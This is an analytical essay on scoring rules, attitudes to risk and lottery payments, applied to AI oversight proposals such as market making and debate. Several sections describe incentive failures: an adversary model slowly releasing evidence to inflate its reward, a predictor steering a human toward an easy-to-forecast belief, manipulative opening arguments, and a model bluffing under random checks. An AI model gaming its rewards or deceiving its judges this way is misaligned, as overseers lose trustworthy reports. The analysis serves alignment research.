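The statistician Leonard Savage characterised the proper rules in 1971, and Healy explains the result with a picture in the 2026 lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Each report is a bet that pays one amount if the event happens and another if it does not. The average value of a bet, plotted against the agent's belief, is a straight line, and a risk-neutral agent picks the bet whose line is highest at its belief. The highest points form a convex curve. Savage's theorem is that a rule is proper exactly when there is some convex curve G that the line for each report r touches at r and never rises above. The score is then s(r, x) = G(r) + g(r)(x − r), where g(r)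 is the slope of the line for r, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The quadratic rule comes from the convex curve G(p) = 1 − p + p², and a designer can derive a proper rule from any other convex curve. For example, the logarithmic rule, which pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

### What a cautious forecaster reports

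Savage's argument that truthful reporting is optimal assumes an agent that ranks payments by their expected value. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who forecasts whether a project will succeed and is paid 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the chance of success is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the guaranteed 75 and so does not report 0.75.

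Milder caution also distorts the report, though by less. Liu and Saona work with exponential utility, under which a payment z has utility −e^(−θz), and a larger θ means more caution. If 100 points count as one unit of payment, setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives the agent's best report under the quadratic rule:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × e^(−θ(2r − 1)).

The table applies this formula to agents that all assign a probability of 0.75. Its middle column expresses each agent's attitude to risk as the sure payment the agent values as much as an even chance of 100 points or nothing. The formula also covers risk-seeking agents, for which θ is negative.

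| θ | Value of an even chance of 100 | Report when the belief is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 62 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 38 | 0.68 |
| 2.3 | 26 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.58 |

At θ = 2.3, the agent is roughly indifferent between reporting the truth and reporting 0.5, but it prefers reporting 0.63 to either. People seem to behave similarly. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) cites an experiment in which the quadratic rule led to overly conservative reports.

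A judge who sees a report of 0.68 therefore can't tell what the agent believes. The report could come from a cautious agent (θ = 1) that believes 0.75, a risk-neutral agent that believes 0.68, or a bold agent (θ = −1) that believes 0.60. If the judge only needs to know whether the event is more likely than not, this ambiguity does no harm, because all three beliefs are above 0.5. It matters more when the judge is interested in small risks. Suppose a company will release a system only if a forecaster puts the chance of a serious failure at 1% or less. A bold agent that believes the chance is 2.6% will report 1%, and the company will release the system.

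### Correcting for a known attitude to risk

If the designer knows θ, the repair is simple. An exponential agent tries to make the average of e^(−θs) as small as possible, so the designer can apply Savage's theorem to that quantity instead of to the payment. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for such an agent exactly when

s(r, x) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where G is now a positive concave curve, one that bends downward, and g(r) is the slope of a line that touches it from above. As θ shrinks to zero, proper rules of this kind approach ordinary ones. For other utility functions, Liu and Saona credit Fang and colleagues (2010) with the general recipe, which is to take a rule that is proper for risk-neutral agents and pay whatever amount of money gives the agent that much utility.

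For θ = 1, one corrected version of the quadratic rule pays 89.8 or 32.4 points for a report of 0.75, depending on the outcome, and a guaranteed 64.3 points for a report of 0.5. To an agent that believes 0.75, the honest report is now worth as much as a guaranteed 72 points, and no other report is worth more. However, the correction itself distorts reports if the designer has θ wrong. For example, a risk-neutral agent that believes 0.75 would report 0.87 under this rule.

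Alternatively, the designer can keep the rule and correct the reports. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, show how to recover true beliefs from reports for exponential utility and one other standard family of utility functions. They also give a two-step procedure in which the agent truthfully reports both its belief and its risk aversion. This depends on the agent having a stable attitude to risk that fits the assumed family.

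If an agent distorts probabilities, for example by treating a 1% chance as 5%, the designer of a scoring rule needs to know more than the agent's utility function. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that a rule fitted to such an agent's utility elicits the distorted weight it puts on the event, so the designer has to work back from that weight to the belief.

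### When the designer does not know the attitude to risk

Schlag and van der Weele prove that no rule with deterministic payments can elicit a probability from every expected-utility agent. The designer can vary the payment only with the report and the outcome, but the agent's belief and utility are both unknown. For an honest report to be optimal, the ratio of the agent's marginal utilities at the two possible payments must equal a number determined by the rule and the belief. When the payments differ, agents with different utilities can have different ratios, so no single rule makes honest reporting optimal for all of them.

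Liu and Saona show that assuming more about the agent does little to avoid this result. They assume exponential utility, so that the designer is missing only the value of θ, and find every rule that is proper for all positive θ. Except for reports of 0 or 1, these rules either make a payment that does not depend on the report, or pay a fixed higher amount when the outcome the agent reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount when it does not. Under the latter type, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same payment. A report of 0 or 1 may carry an extra penalty if it is wrong.

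The proof first considers extremely cautious agents. As θ grows without limit, the agent cares only about the worst payment it might get. Every report short of certainty must therefore have the same worst payment, because otherwise extremely cautious agents would all choose the report whose worst payment is highest. If two reports pay this worst amount on the same outcome, they must also pay the same on the other outcome, because otherwise one would be better at every belief. These reports therefore offer at most two different bets, one on each outcome. An extremely cautious agent chooses the bet less likely to pay the worst amount, so it switches at a belief of exactly one half. Less cautious agents switch there too only if the two bets have the same prize.

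Liu and Saona summarise a similar 2011 result by Nicolas Lambert, which covers a much broader class of agents. These agents assign probabilities to events and judge a bet only by the chances of each payment, but need not maximise expected utility. Lambert found that payments fixed in advance for each outcome can generally elicit only whether an event is more likely than its complement. Together the two results imply that a designer gains almost nothing by narrowing the possibilities to a one-parameter family, because a single unknown number is enough to rule out precise forecasts.

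The restriction to one half is also a serious limit. Suppose the designer wants to know only whether the probability that a program is safe is above 90%. A natural scheme offers 10 points for saying "above" if the program proves safe, and 90 points for saying "below" if it fails. A risk-neutral agent switches at 90%, as intended. An agent whose utility is the square root of its payment values the larger prize only three times as much as the smaller one, so it switches at 75% and would say "above" for a program with a 20% chance of failure.

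The designer can measure the agent's attitude to risk and correct for it, as Chambers and colleagues propose. The designer can also keep the payments small, an approach Healy attributes to Savage, because most smooth utility functions are nearly linear over a short range. With payments a tenth as large, the θ = 1 agent that believes 0.75 reports 0.74 instead of 0.68. But smaller payments also shrink the reward for honesty, so anything else the agent cares about matters more by comparison. A third option, which Lambert's result suggests, is to pay in chances to win a fixed prize. This replaces the assumption of risk neutrality with an assumption about compound lotteries.

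Besides honest reports, a designer wants the agent to put in whatever effort it takes to form a belief worth reporting. In an example from Liu and Saona, an assessment moves a forecaster's belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. Under a rule that pays 1 for naming the outcome that occurs and 0 otherwise, the assessment is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral agent. Under the quadratic rule, it is worth only 0.0625. Liu and Saona prove that, for two outcomes and payments between 0 and 1, some rule that treats all reports on the same side of the starting belief alike gives the strongest possible incentive to do the work. The rule that best motivates the work may therefore not reward a precise answer.

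### Chaining the rewards in a market

A market scoring rule turns a scoring rule for one forecaster into a market for many. The market opens with a probability, and traders take turns changing it. Each trader receives the score of their new probability and, in effect, pays the previous forecaster the score of the probability it replaced.

In a market that uses the quadratic rule with 100 points and opens at a price of 0.5, one trader moves the price to 0.75 and a second moves it to 0.9. If the event happens, the first trader gains 93.75 − 75 = 18.75 points and the second gains 99 − 93.75 = 5.25. If it does not, they lose 31.25 and 24.75. The intermediate scores cancel when the gains and losses are added up, so the organiser pays only the difference between the scores of the final and opening prices, which can't exceed 25 points however many traders take part.

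A trader can't affect the previous trader's score, which is subtracted from its own, so a risk-neutral trader with a single turn does best to move the price to its true belief. If it believes 0.75, it expects to earn 6.25 points by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75. A cautious trader's safe choice is to leave the price alone, so its report is biased toward the previous price instead of toward one half. With risk aversion θ = 1 and a belief of 0.75, it moves a price of 0.5 up to only 0.68 and a price of 0.9 down to only 0.79.

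Several cautious traders who share a belief, however, can correct the error together. After the first moves the price to 0.68, a second with the same belief and attitude to risk moves it to 0.73, and a third to between 0.74 and 0.75. The first trader bears most of the risk, and each later one needs to take on only a little more to correct the remaining error. Markets with many separate traders therefore depend less on risk neutrality than a single forecaster does. This advantage disappears if the traders are copies of one model that care about their combined reward, because together they bear all the risk that a single trader would.

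A different problem is that traders with more than one turn may profit by waiting. Suppose two coins each land heads 60% of the time, and the market is about whether they match. Each of two traders sees one coin. A trader who moves first, and honestly, learns little from its own coin. The second trader can work out the first coin from the new price, so it knows the answer. On average, the first earns about 1 point and the second earns 24, so each would like the other to go first.

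*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) analyzes when traders in a prediction market reveal what they know immediately and when they delay. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, like a barometer reading and a cloudy sky for someone forecasting rain. They are complements if each is worth more, like temperature and dew point. Each is a weak predictor of rain alone, but a small gap between them is a strong one. Under the strong versions of these definitions, traders with substitutes reveal what they know immediately in every equilibrium, and traders with complements delay as long as possible. Chen and Waggoner also looked for ways to design a market that turns given pieces of information into substitutes, but their general results were mostly negative. A guarantee of prompt honesty therefore requires either that the traders' information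 be substitutes or that the traders not look ahead.

### AI safety via market making

*AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal, relies on traders that do not look ahead. It adapts debate by replacing the two debaters with a predictor, M, and an adversary, Adv. Training on a yes-or-no question works as follows.

1. M predicts the probability that a human will assign to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
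2. Adv, which can also query M, writes an argument intended to change M's prediction as much as possible.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and M predicts again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

At each step M receives p* ln(m) + (1 − p*) ln(1 − m), where m is M's prediction and p* is the human's final belief. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with p* in place of a yes-or-no outcome, so the market can settle even if nobody learns the true answer. Adv receives the distance between M's predictions before and after Adv's argument. After training, the developers discard Adv and use M to answer questions.

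The proposal illustrates the idea with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If "yes" shares cost 50 cents and the trader can raise the true probability to 80%, every dollar spent on shares returns $1.60 on average. The further the trader can move the probability from the price, the larger the average profit. A stable price therefore suggests that no trader can still profit this way. If the event is the human's final belief and traders influence it by making arguments, a stable price is a forecast of what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument.

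Risk neutrality matters less here than in an ordinary market. If M can determine that the human will end at 0.75, its reward for each prediction is certain, and predicting 0.75 earns the most whatever M's attitude to risk. Adv's reward is never negative, so an argument that might shift the prediction is always at least as good as one that can't. Risk aversion can affect which argument Adv tries first, but it gives Adv no reason to stop while any argument might still shift the prediction.

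M's attitude to risk matters when M is unsure what the human will finally believe. Suppose M assigns probability 3/4 to a final belief of 0.95 and probability 1/4 to a final belief of 0.15. A risk-neutral M predicts the average, 0.75. An M with exponential utility and θ = 1, with reward measured in natural-log units, predicts 0.66. M is likely to be most uncertain before it has seen any arguments, which is when users would consult it after training.

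### Myopia

The proposal requires both models to be myopic, meaning each optimises only its reward for the current step. An Adv that looks ahead could earn more by releasing its information slowly. Suppose M starts at 0.5 and the full evidence would take it to 0 or 1. Presenting everything at once earns Adv 0.5. If Adv splits the evidence so that each piece moves M up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, M takes 25 steps on average to reach 0 or 1, and Adv earns an average of 2.5. With steps of 0.01, it earns an average of 25. This kind of splitting is why Paul Christiano had rejected an earlier scheme by Katja Grace, which rewards a possible liar for changing the listener's mind.

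A market scoring rule does not have this weakness, because its intermediate payments cancel. Paying Adv the square of each shift would have a similar effect if M updates correctly on the evidence, since 25 steps of 0.1 earn 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 on average, the same as one step of 0.5. But equal averages remove the incentive to take many small steps only if Adv is risk-neutral, so this change would reduce the need for myopia but reintroduce the assumption of risk neutrality.

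*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls a predictor myopic, in a slightly different sense, if it makes each output the best prediction it can instead of choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. Without this property, M might steer the human toward a belief that is easy to forecast. Even a single prediction can influence the outcome it predicts, so *AI safety via market making* also calls for M to ignore the effects of its own output.

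The proposal calls market making's need for myopia an advantage over debate. Debaters must also be myopic, caring only about the current debate and not later ones. That is hard to check, because an inspector who finds a model planning several steps ahead must also work out whether its plans extend past the end of the debate. In market making, any planning beyond the current step is a warning sign. Under the proposal, a human would estimate, with M's help, the probability that each model is non-myopic and penalise the model accordingly. Nobody has shown that this check works, and it relies on M to help inspect itself.

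### What the equilibrium claim needs

Even with myopic models, a stable prediction from M deserves trust only if several other conditions hold. Commenters on *AI safety via market making* challenged most of these conditions, and its author replied.

- The human must end up closer to the truth after hearing more arguments. The author concedes that some false arguments may persuade people more than any true one, as in debate, and hopes that letting Adv question earlier copies of itself would expose lies.
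- The human must read the whole transcript. A reader pointed out that Adv's first message might manipulate the human into an extreme answer and into ignoring everything after it. M's prediction would then be perfectly stable. The same reader noted that debate has this problem too.
- The human's belief must settle within the time allowed. Another reader asked what M would do with a question as hard for the human as the merits of liberal democracy would have been for an educated person in 1690, since people still argue about those. The author replied that the answer depends on how M generalises from questions that people settle faster, which theory can't yet predict.
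- The human must be able to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, which is harder than judging which of two debaters is right. To add up a long list when each argument may cover only two numbers, a debate needs a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Market making seems to need one that grows with the length itself.

The author answered the last objection by letting Adv cite M's own predictions as evidence. The human could accept a total for the whole list if M's predicted totals for the two halves add up to it. If M is right about shorter lists, it is then right about longer ones, and the author argued that the method could in principle handle any computable problem. But the human now has to trust unchecked predictions, which could support each other in a circle. In the critic's example, M's false belief that 2 + 5 = 8 supports the false claim that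 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. The human can prevent this by accepting only arguments that rest on simpler questions. That works for lists of numbers, but the critic doubted that most real questions have an obvious simpler version, and the author claimed only that the method should be possible in theory.

Another objection is that training may have no stable point to reach. Suppose that in a one-round game, M and Adv know a coin landed heads, but the human does not and will say 0.5 unless Adv reveals the coin. If Adv always reveals it, M learns to predict 1, and Adv can then earn 0.5 by staying silent. If Adv always stays silent, M learns to predict 0.5, and Adv can then earn 0.5 by revealing the coin. In the only equilibrium, Adv reveals the coin half the time and M predicts 0.75, so either choice moves the prediction by 0.25.

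Extra rounds reduce the error. Backward induction from the last round gives M an opening prediction of 0.875 with two rounds, 0.9375 with three and above 0.999 with ten. With one hidden fact and plenty of rounds, the prediction gets very close to what an informed human would believe. But the critic's example has far more coins than rounds, so Adv always has another surprising fact to reveal, and M has no incentive to settle on the true count.

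The author replied that an adversary that randomises to be unpredictable to M is not myopic in the intended sense. Adv should choose the best argument against M as it is, ignoring how its own behaviour shaped M's training. The author compared this to causal decision theory applied to the reward for a single step. But the one-round case still fails under this stricter definition, because silence is Adv's best choice against an M that predicts 1. The critic also doubted that training would produce such an adversary, and the author agreed that ordinary myopic training does not guarantee it.

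### Experiments with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In each trial, one copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability, and another copy argued for whatever would shift that probability most. The first copy then answered again with the arguments in view, and this repeated until it had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The study compared the accuracy of the first and final answers on five sets of questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge and everyday ethics.

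Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The Qwen3 models gained most, improving by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each set. The GPT models gained an average of 2.7 points on the misconceptions and lost 1 on questions about justice. The Llama models gained 5 points and lost 0.9 on the same two sets. Mid-sized models tended to benefit most. Qwen3 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on every set, while the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models lost a little accuracy on four of the five. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve.

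Gho and colleagues also found that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its own starting point. The gains over the first answer are harder to interpret because that answer came from a single attempt, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model several chances to think again. The stopping rule is also loose, since a model that moved from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.6 would count as settled even though it had just changed its answer.

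These experiments did not test the incentives in the 2020 proposal. Gho and colleagues prompted the models to play their roles instead of training them on its rewards, and no human gave a final belief for the predictions to match. The results suggest that arguing against a model's answer often improves it, but they do not show whether a model rewarded for accurate predictions would report its predictions honestly or shift them toward a safer number.

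## Reduction of compound lotteries when rewards are chances to win

A designer who does not know a forecaster's attitude to risk can offer one fixed prize and let the score set the chance of winning it. The standard way to do this is the binarized scoring rule. The forecaster reports a probability r for an event, and x is again 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The designer then draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error (r − x)² is below that number. The forecaster therefore wins with probability 1 − (r − x)², its score under the quadratic rule.

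The table shows what four reports are worth to a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.75.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.68 | 89.8% | 53.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.75 | 93.75% | 43.75% | 81.25% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 19% | 79% |

The honest report gives an overall chance of winning of 0.75 × 0.9375 + 0.25 × 0.4375 = 0.8125. The overall chance equals the average payment under the quadratic rule, so no other report can raise it.

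Attitude to risk no longer matters because, as in a win-or-lose debate, there are only two final outcomes. The cautious analyst who preferred a sure 75 points to the honest report now chooses between two chances of winning the same prize, 81.25% with the honest report and 75% with the alternative.

The conversion works only for scores with fixed upper and lower limits, so a protocol that uses the logarithmic rule, such as *AI safety via market making*, would first have to replace it with a bounded rule.

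### Where reduction enters

The forecaster has to work out the last column of the table for itself, because the rule offers two lotteries in sequence. First the event determines which of the two middle columns applies, and then the prize is drawn. Honesty is best for an agent that combines the probabilities from both stages into an overall chance of winning and cares only about that chance. This is the reduction assumption.

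An agent that values the stages separately treats a chance of winning as if it were money in hand. Suppose it dislikes variation in that chance as much as the θ = 1 agent of the previous section disliked variation in payments. It then values the honest report, which leads to a chance of either 93.75% or 43.75%, as highly as a guaranteed 78.7% chance, and a report of 0.68 as highly as a guaranteed 79.5% chance. So it reports 0.68, as it would for money, and lowers its overall chance of winning by half a percentage point. An agent that considers only the worse of the two middle columns reports 0.50.

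Liu and Saona note that an agent that maximises the expected utility of its final payment assigns a compound lottery the same value whether it evaluates it in two steps or all at once. The agent in the example gets a different answer because it is cautious about the event but not about the draw.

The designer can't remove the second stage by drawing the number first and announcing it. If the number were 0.3, any report between about 0.46 and 0.54 would have a squared error below 0.3 whatever the outcome, so the forecaster could be certain of winning without revealing its belief.

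### What the agent has to satisfy

In 1961, the statistician Cedric Smith proposed paying people in lottery tickets. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf independently had the same idea in 1979 and used it in experiments on bargaining, where predictions depend on the players' attitudes to risk. Franklin Allen applied it to probability reports in 1987. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009; journal version 2013) extended it to almost anything a designer might want to know about a belief. With squared error, for example, an agent does best to report the mean of an uncertain quantity, and with absolute error, the median.

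Hossain and Okui also show that the agent only needs to respect stochastic dominance, not maximise expected utility. With a single prize, respecting stochastic dominance means preferring a higher overall chance of winning.

The relevant condition is probabilistic sophistication, which economists usually trace to a 1992 paper by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. A probabilistically sophisticated agent assigns probabilities to events, judges a bet only by the resulting probability of each final outcome, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. Expected utility adds the independence axiom, which the binarized rule does not require. An agent that treats a 1% chance as 5% can still report honestly if it calculates its overall chance of winning before distorting it. It may misreport if it distorts the chances at each stage and then combines them.

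Some theories of choice require a further precaution. In the original version of prospect theory, an agent weights the chances of winning and losing separately, and the weights need not add to one. Suppose it treats 99% as 97% and 1% as 5%, and losers get a consolation payment worth 0.8 of the prize. It then values a 99% chance of the prize at 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 1.01, which is more than the prize for certain. Hossain and Okui avoid this by giving losers nothing or charging them a penalty.

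Rewarding an agent with chances to win a prize does not correct for the agent's outside stakes in the event. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that binarized rules still assume the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. An agent that believes the probability is 1/2, but values the prize twice as much if the event happens, does best by reporting 2/3.

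### Do lottery tickets make people risk-neutral?

If people satisfy reduction and prefer winning, they should be risk neutral in lottery tickets, always choosing the option with the most tickets on average. *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, 1995; journal version 1999) tested this by rewarding one group with tickets and another with money for choosing among lotteries and valuing them. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when participants could easily look up each option's average and spread, so a lack of information about the averages does not explain it. Most experimenters then stopped using the method.

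Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, argued for bringing back the binary lottery procedure. They reduced the experiment to simple choices between lotteries, so that the result would not depend on strategic behaviour or the independence axiom. Their participants were generally risk-averse with money, and moved significantly toward risk neutrality when paid in chances to win a prize. However, the theory predicts much more than a shift in that direction, because everyone should act as if risk-neutral when there is a single prize.

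Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, tested whether rewarding people with chances to win makes them risk neutral. They gave 119 people tokens that each added one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. In one task, participants chose among four coin tosses, which paid 38 tokens either way, 52 or 28, 72 or 16, and 84 or 0. The third toss has the highest average, at 44 tokens, but only 34% chose it, while 58% chose one of the two safer options. In another task, participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and 17% switched to the riskier one at the point that maximised their chance of winning. Only 11 of 110 people made the best choices in both tasks. Choices in the second task did not differ significantly from those of 947 people who had faced the same lotteries for money in the same laboratory.

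These results conflict on whether tickets help, hurt or do nothing, but none supports assuming that people reliably multiply the probabilities. Oechssler and Sofianos mention that paying people the average result of many draws seems to work better. Averaging removes most of the risk itself, so the agent has less to multiply. A designer can do this for a random check that is easy to repeat, but not for an event that happens only once.

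### Does the binarized rule get honest reports?

Hossain and Okui asked 153 students in Japan for the probability that a ball drawn from an urn would be a certain colour. The students knew how many of the 100 balls had each colour, so they could find the right answer by counting. Each student gave one report under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule. The mean squared error was 105.9 under the binarized rule and 170.1 under the quadratic rule, or typical errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points. More risk-averse students leaned further toward 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as the theory predicts. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same advantage for the binarized rule when each person faced only one of the two rules.

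Outperforming the quadratic rule does not make the binarized rule truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the chance that a random draw would select a red urn, such as 20%, and asked them to report it. The prize was $8, and everyone read that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning. Three groups of about 60 people differed in what else they saw.

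| What participants saw | False reports overall | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator that multiplies through | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No chances of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who knew the incentives in detail reported less honestly than people who had only the general assurance, and their false reports tended toward 50%. A fourth group started without the details and learned its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

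Danz and colleagues use the last column to estimate how much each cause contributes to the false reports. They attribute about a quarter of the false reports to failure to multiply the probabilities, 38% to confusion about the task itself, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. The first estimate is rough because the calculator's overall effect was not statistically significant, although the lean toward 50% disappeared in the calculator group.

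The other feature could be a wish to hedge. If the true chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth eight cents on average. But if the urn turns out to be blue, it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%. One participant, who claimed to dislike risk, mostly reported 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The agent that looks only at the worse column reasons the same way. Ordinary risk aversion does not seem to explain the false reports, since participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict them.

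To test the incentives alone, Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose from eleven pairs of winning chances, with no mention of reporting a belief. When red had a 20% chance, 51% chose a more balanced pair than the best one, and 20% chose a more extreme pair.

The two sides of the dispute are mostly compatible. Hossain and Okui showed that the binarized rule does better than the quadratic rule, and Danz and colleagues showed that many people still do not respond to it as the theory predicts. The most honest group in the later study had no numbers to respond to, so its members were probably honest more because they trusted the experimenters' assurance than because of the rule. A designer who copied that approach would be relying on the agent's trust, which a truthfulness guarantee is supposed to make unnecessary.

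### Contests with a single prize

When there is only one prize, such as a contract or a place at the top of a leaderboard, giving it to the forecaster with the highest score breaks the incentive to report truthfully, even if the scoring rule is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first scores higher only if the event does not happen, so it believes it has a 20% chance of winning. If it reports 0.95 instead, it wins if the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance.

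Real contestants reason this way. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this problem can persist as the number of events grows, contrary to a common assumption, because a forecaster with a large lead has a reason to protect it. Suppose there are ten coins, each of which lands on one side 90% of the time. An expert knows each coin's likely side, and a rival reports 50% for every coin. If the expert reports 90% for the likely sides, it beats the rival when fewer than three coins land on their unlikely side and ties at three. If it reports 70%, it wins when up to three do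 and ties at four. With ties split evenly, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises the expert's chance of winning from about 96% to 99%. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each is unsure enough about the other's reports and about who is ahead.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without random draws can always make honesty strictly best. With one event and the other reports fixed, a forecaster's report determines only whether they win or lose under each of the two outcomes, so there are four possible combinations. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so many of them must lead to the same combination.

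Their solution is the event-lottery mechanism, which awards the prize by a weighted draw. With n forecasters and a proper scoring rule whose scores lie between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to one. A forecaster's report can't change the other scores, so it can raise its chance of winning only by raising its own expected score. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the quadratic rule gives the first forecaster a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it does not. Given its belief of 0.8, its overall chance is 50.5%, and reporting 0.95 would lower that to 49.4%. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores would also produce valid probabilities, but the sum differs between outcomes, which would distort the incentives again.

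Making truthful reporting optimal means that the best forecaster often loses. With n entrants, no one can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster wins a 100-entrant contest at most 2% of the time. The incentive to report truthfully is also very weak, since misreporting by ten percentage points in that contest lowers a forecaster's chance of winning by only 0.01 percentage points.

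With many events, Witkowski and colleagues can avoid most of the first problem by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches one. This version is truthful only if forecasters also believe the events are independent. It depends more on their ability to reduce compound lotteries, because each forecaster must combine the draws for all events into one chance of finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues therefore require forecasters to be probabilistically sophisticated, but not to maximize expected utility.

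### Debates that already pay in chances

In any debate that ends in a win or a loss, the debaters' rewards are chances to win. The role of reduction is easiest to see when the judge's verdict is itself random. A judge who finds Alice's case 70% convincing could give her a score of 0.7 or declare her the winner with probability 70%. Using the score assumes that Alice is risk-neutral, while using the random verdict assumes that she reduces compound lotteries by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages.

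The draw would help with the losing debater described earlier, who could argue soberly or gamble on a confusing argument. Suppose the judge converts scores linearly into chances of winning, from 0% at −1 to 100% at 1. The sober argument, which scores −0.2, wins 40% of the time. The confusing argument has a 20% chance of leading to a certain win and otherwise leaves a 20% chance of winning, for 36% overall. A debater that considers only its overall chance of winning will argue soberly, however much it likes risk. A debater that squares each chance of winning before averaging over the two cases will still prefer the confusing argument, which it values at 0.23, to the sober one, which it values at 0.16.

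Doubly-efficient debate also relies on reduction, because chance enters at many steps of the argument and again in the human judgement. The winning rates in its theorem are overall probabilities, so they motivate only a debater that correctly combines the probabilities from each stage.

The debate protocol based on fractional block sensitivity requires less of Alice. If she is honest and right, she wins at every branch of every stage, so she has no probabilities to multiply. She only has to prefer a certain win to a lottery that might end in a loss. Bob does have to multiply probabilities, because his prescribed strategy may catch a lie only rarely in a single run and becomes nearly certain to win only after many repetitions. If the human judge sometimes errs at random, an honest Alice is no longer certain to win either, and must compare one compound lottery with another.

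## Independence when one item is checked at random

A judge who can't check everything can ask an agent for many answers, then check and reward only one, drawn at random. Li and colleagues' debate does this when Bob samples a sub-claim for the human to judge, and a company might do it by reviewing one in fifty of a model's code changes. Experimental economists face the same choice when they ask participants several questions. In the talk *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014) looked at 34 experiments with several tasks that leading journals published in 2011. Twenty paid participants for every task, and eight paid for one task drawn at random.

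Rewarding every correct answer can encourage hedging. Suppose a model believes there is a 60% chance that a program has a certain bug, and the answers to two of the judge's questions depend on it. If each correct answer earns a point, answering "bug" both times has a 60% chance of earning 2 points. Answering "bug" once and "no bug" once earns 1 point for certain, which a cautious model may prefer. If the judge instead checks only one of the two answers, chosen at random, and rewards it if it is correct, the split answers have a 50% chance of earning the reward, compared with 60% for the honest ones.

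The usual argument for random checks is that each answer matters only if the judge draws its question, so the agent should give each answer as if it were the only one. This holds for an agent that maximises its average score. With n questions, the average is (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n, where each Sᵢ is the expected score on one question and depends only on the answer to that question, so the agent maximises the average by maximising each term separately.

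For other agents, the guarantee needs a further premise. If an agent prefers one answer to another when the judge is certain to check its answer, it must still prefer that answer when the check is only one possible outcome of a lottery and the other outcomes stay the same. This is independence applied across stages, which economists call compound independence.

### The common-ratio example

Suppose a model can submit an honest report, which earns 3,000 points for certain, or a bluff, which has an 80% chance of fooling the judge and earning 4,000 points and otherwise earns nothing. The model prefers the honest report. The judge then examines only 25% of reports, chosen at random, and gives no points for the rest. The honest report now has a 25% chance of earning 3,000 points, and the bluff has a 20% chance of earning 4,000. Many people who prefer the certain 3,000 in the first case prefer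 the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. A model with the same preferences would be honest under full checking and bluff under random checking.

No expected-utility agent can have both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference means the utility of 3,000 is more than 80% of the utility of 4,000, and the second means it is less.

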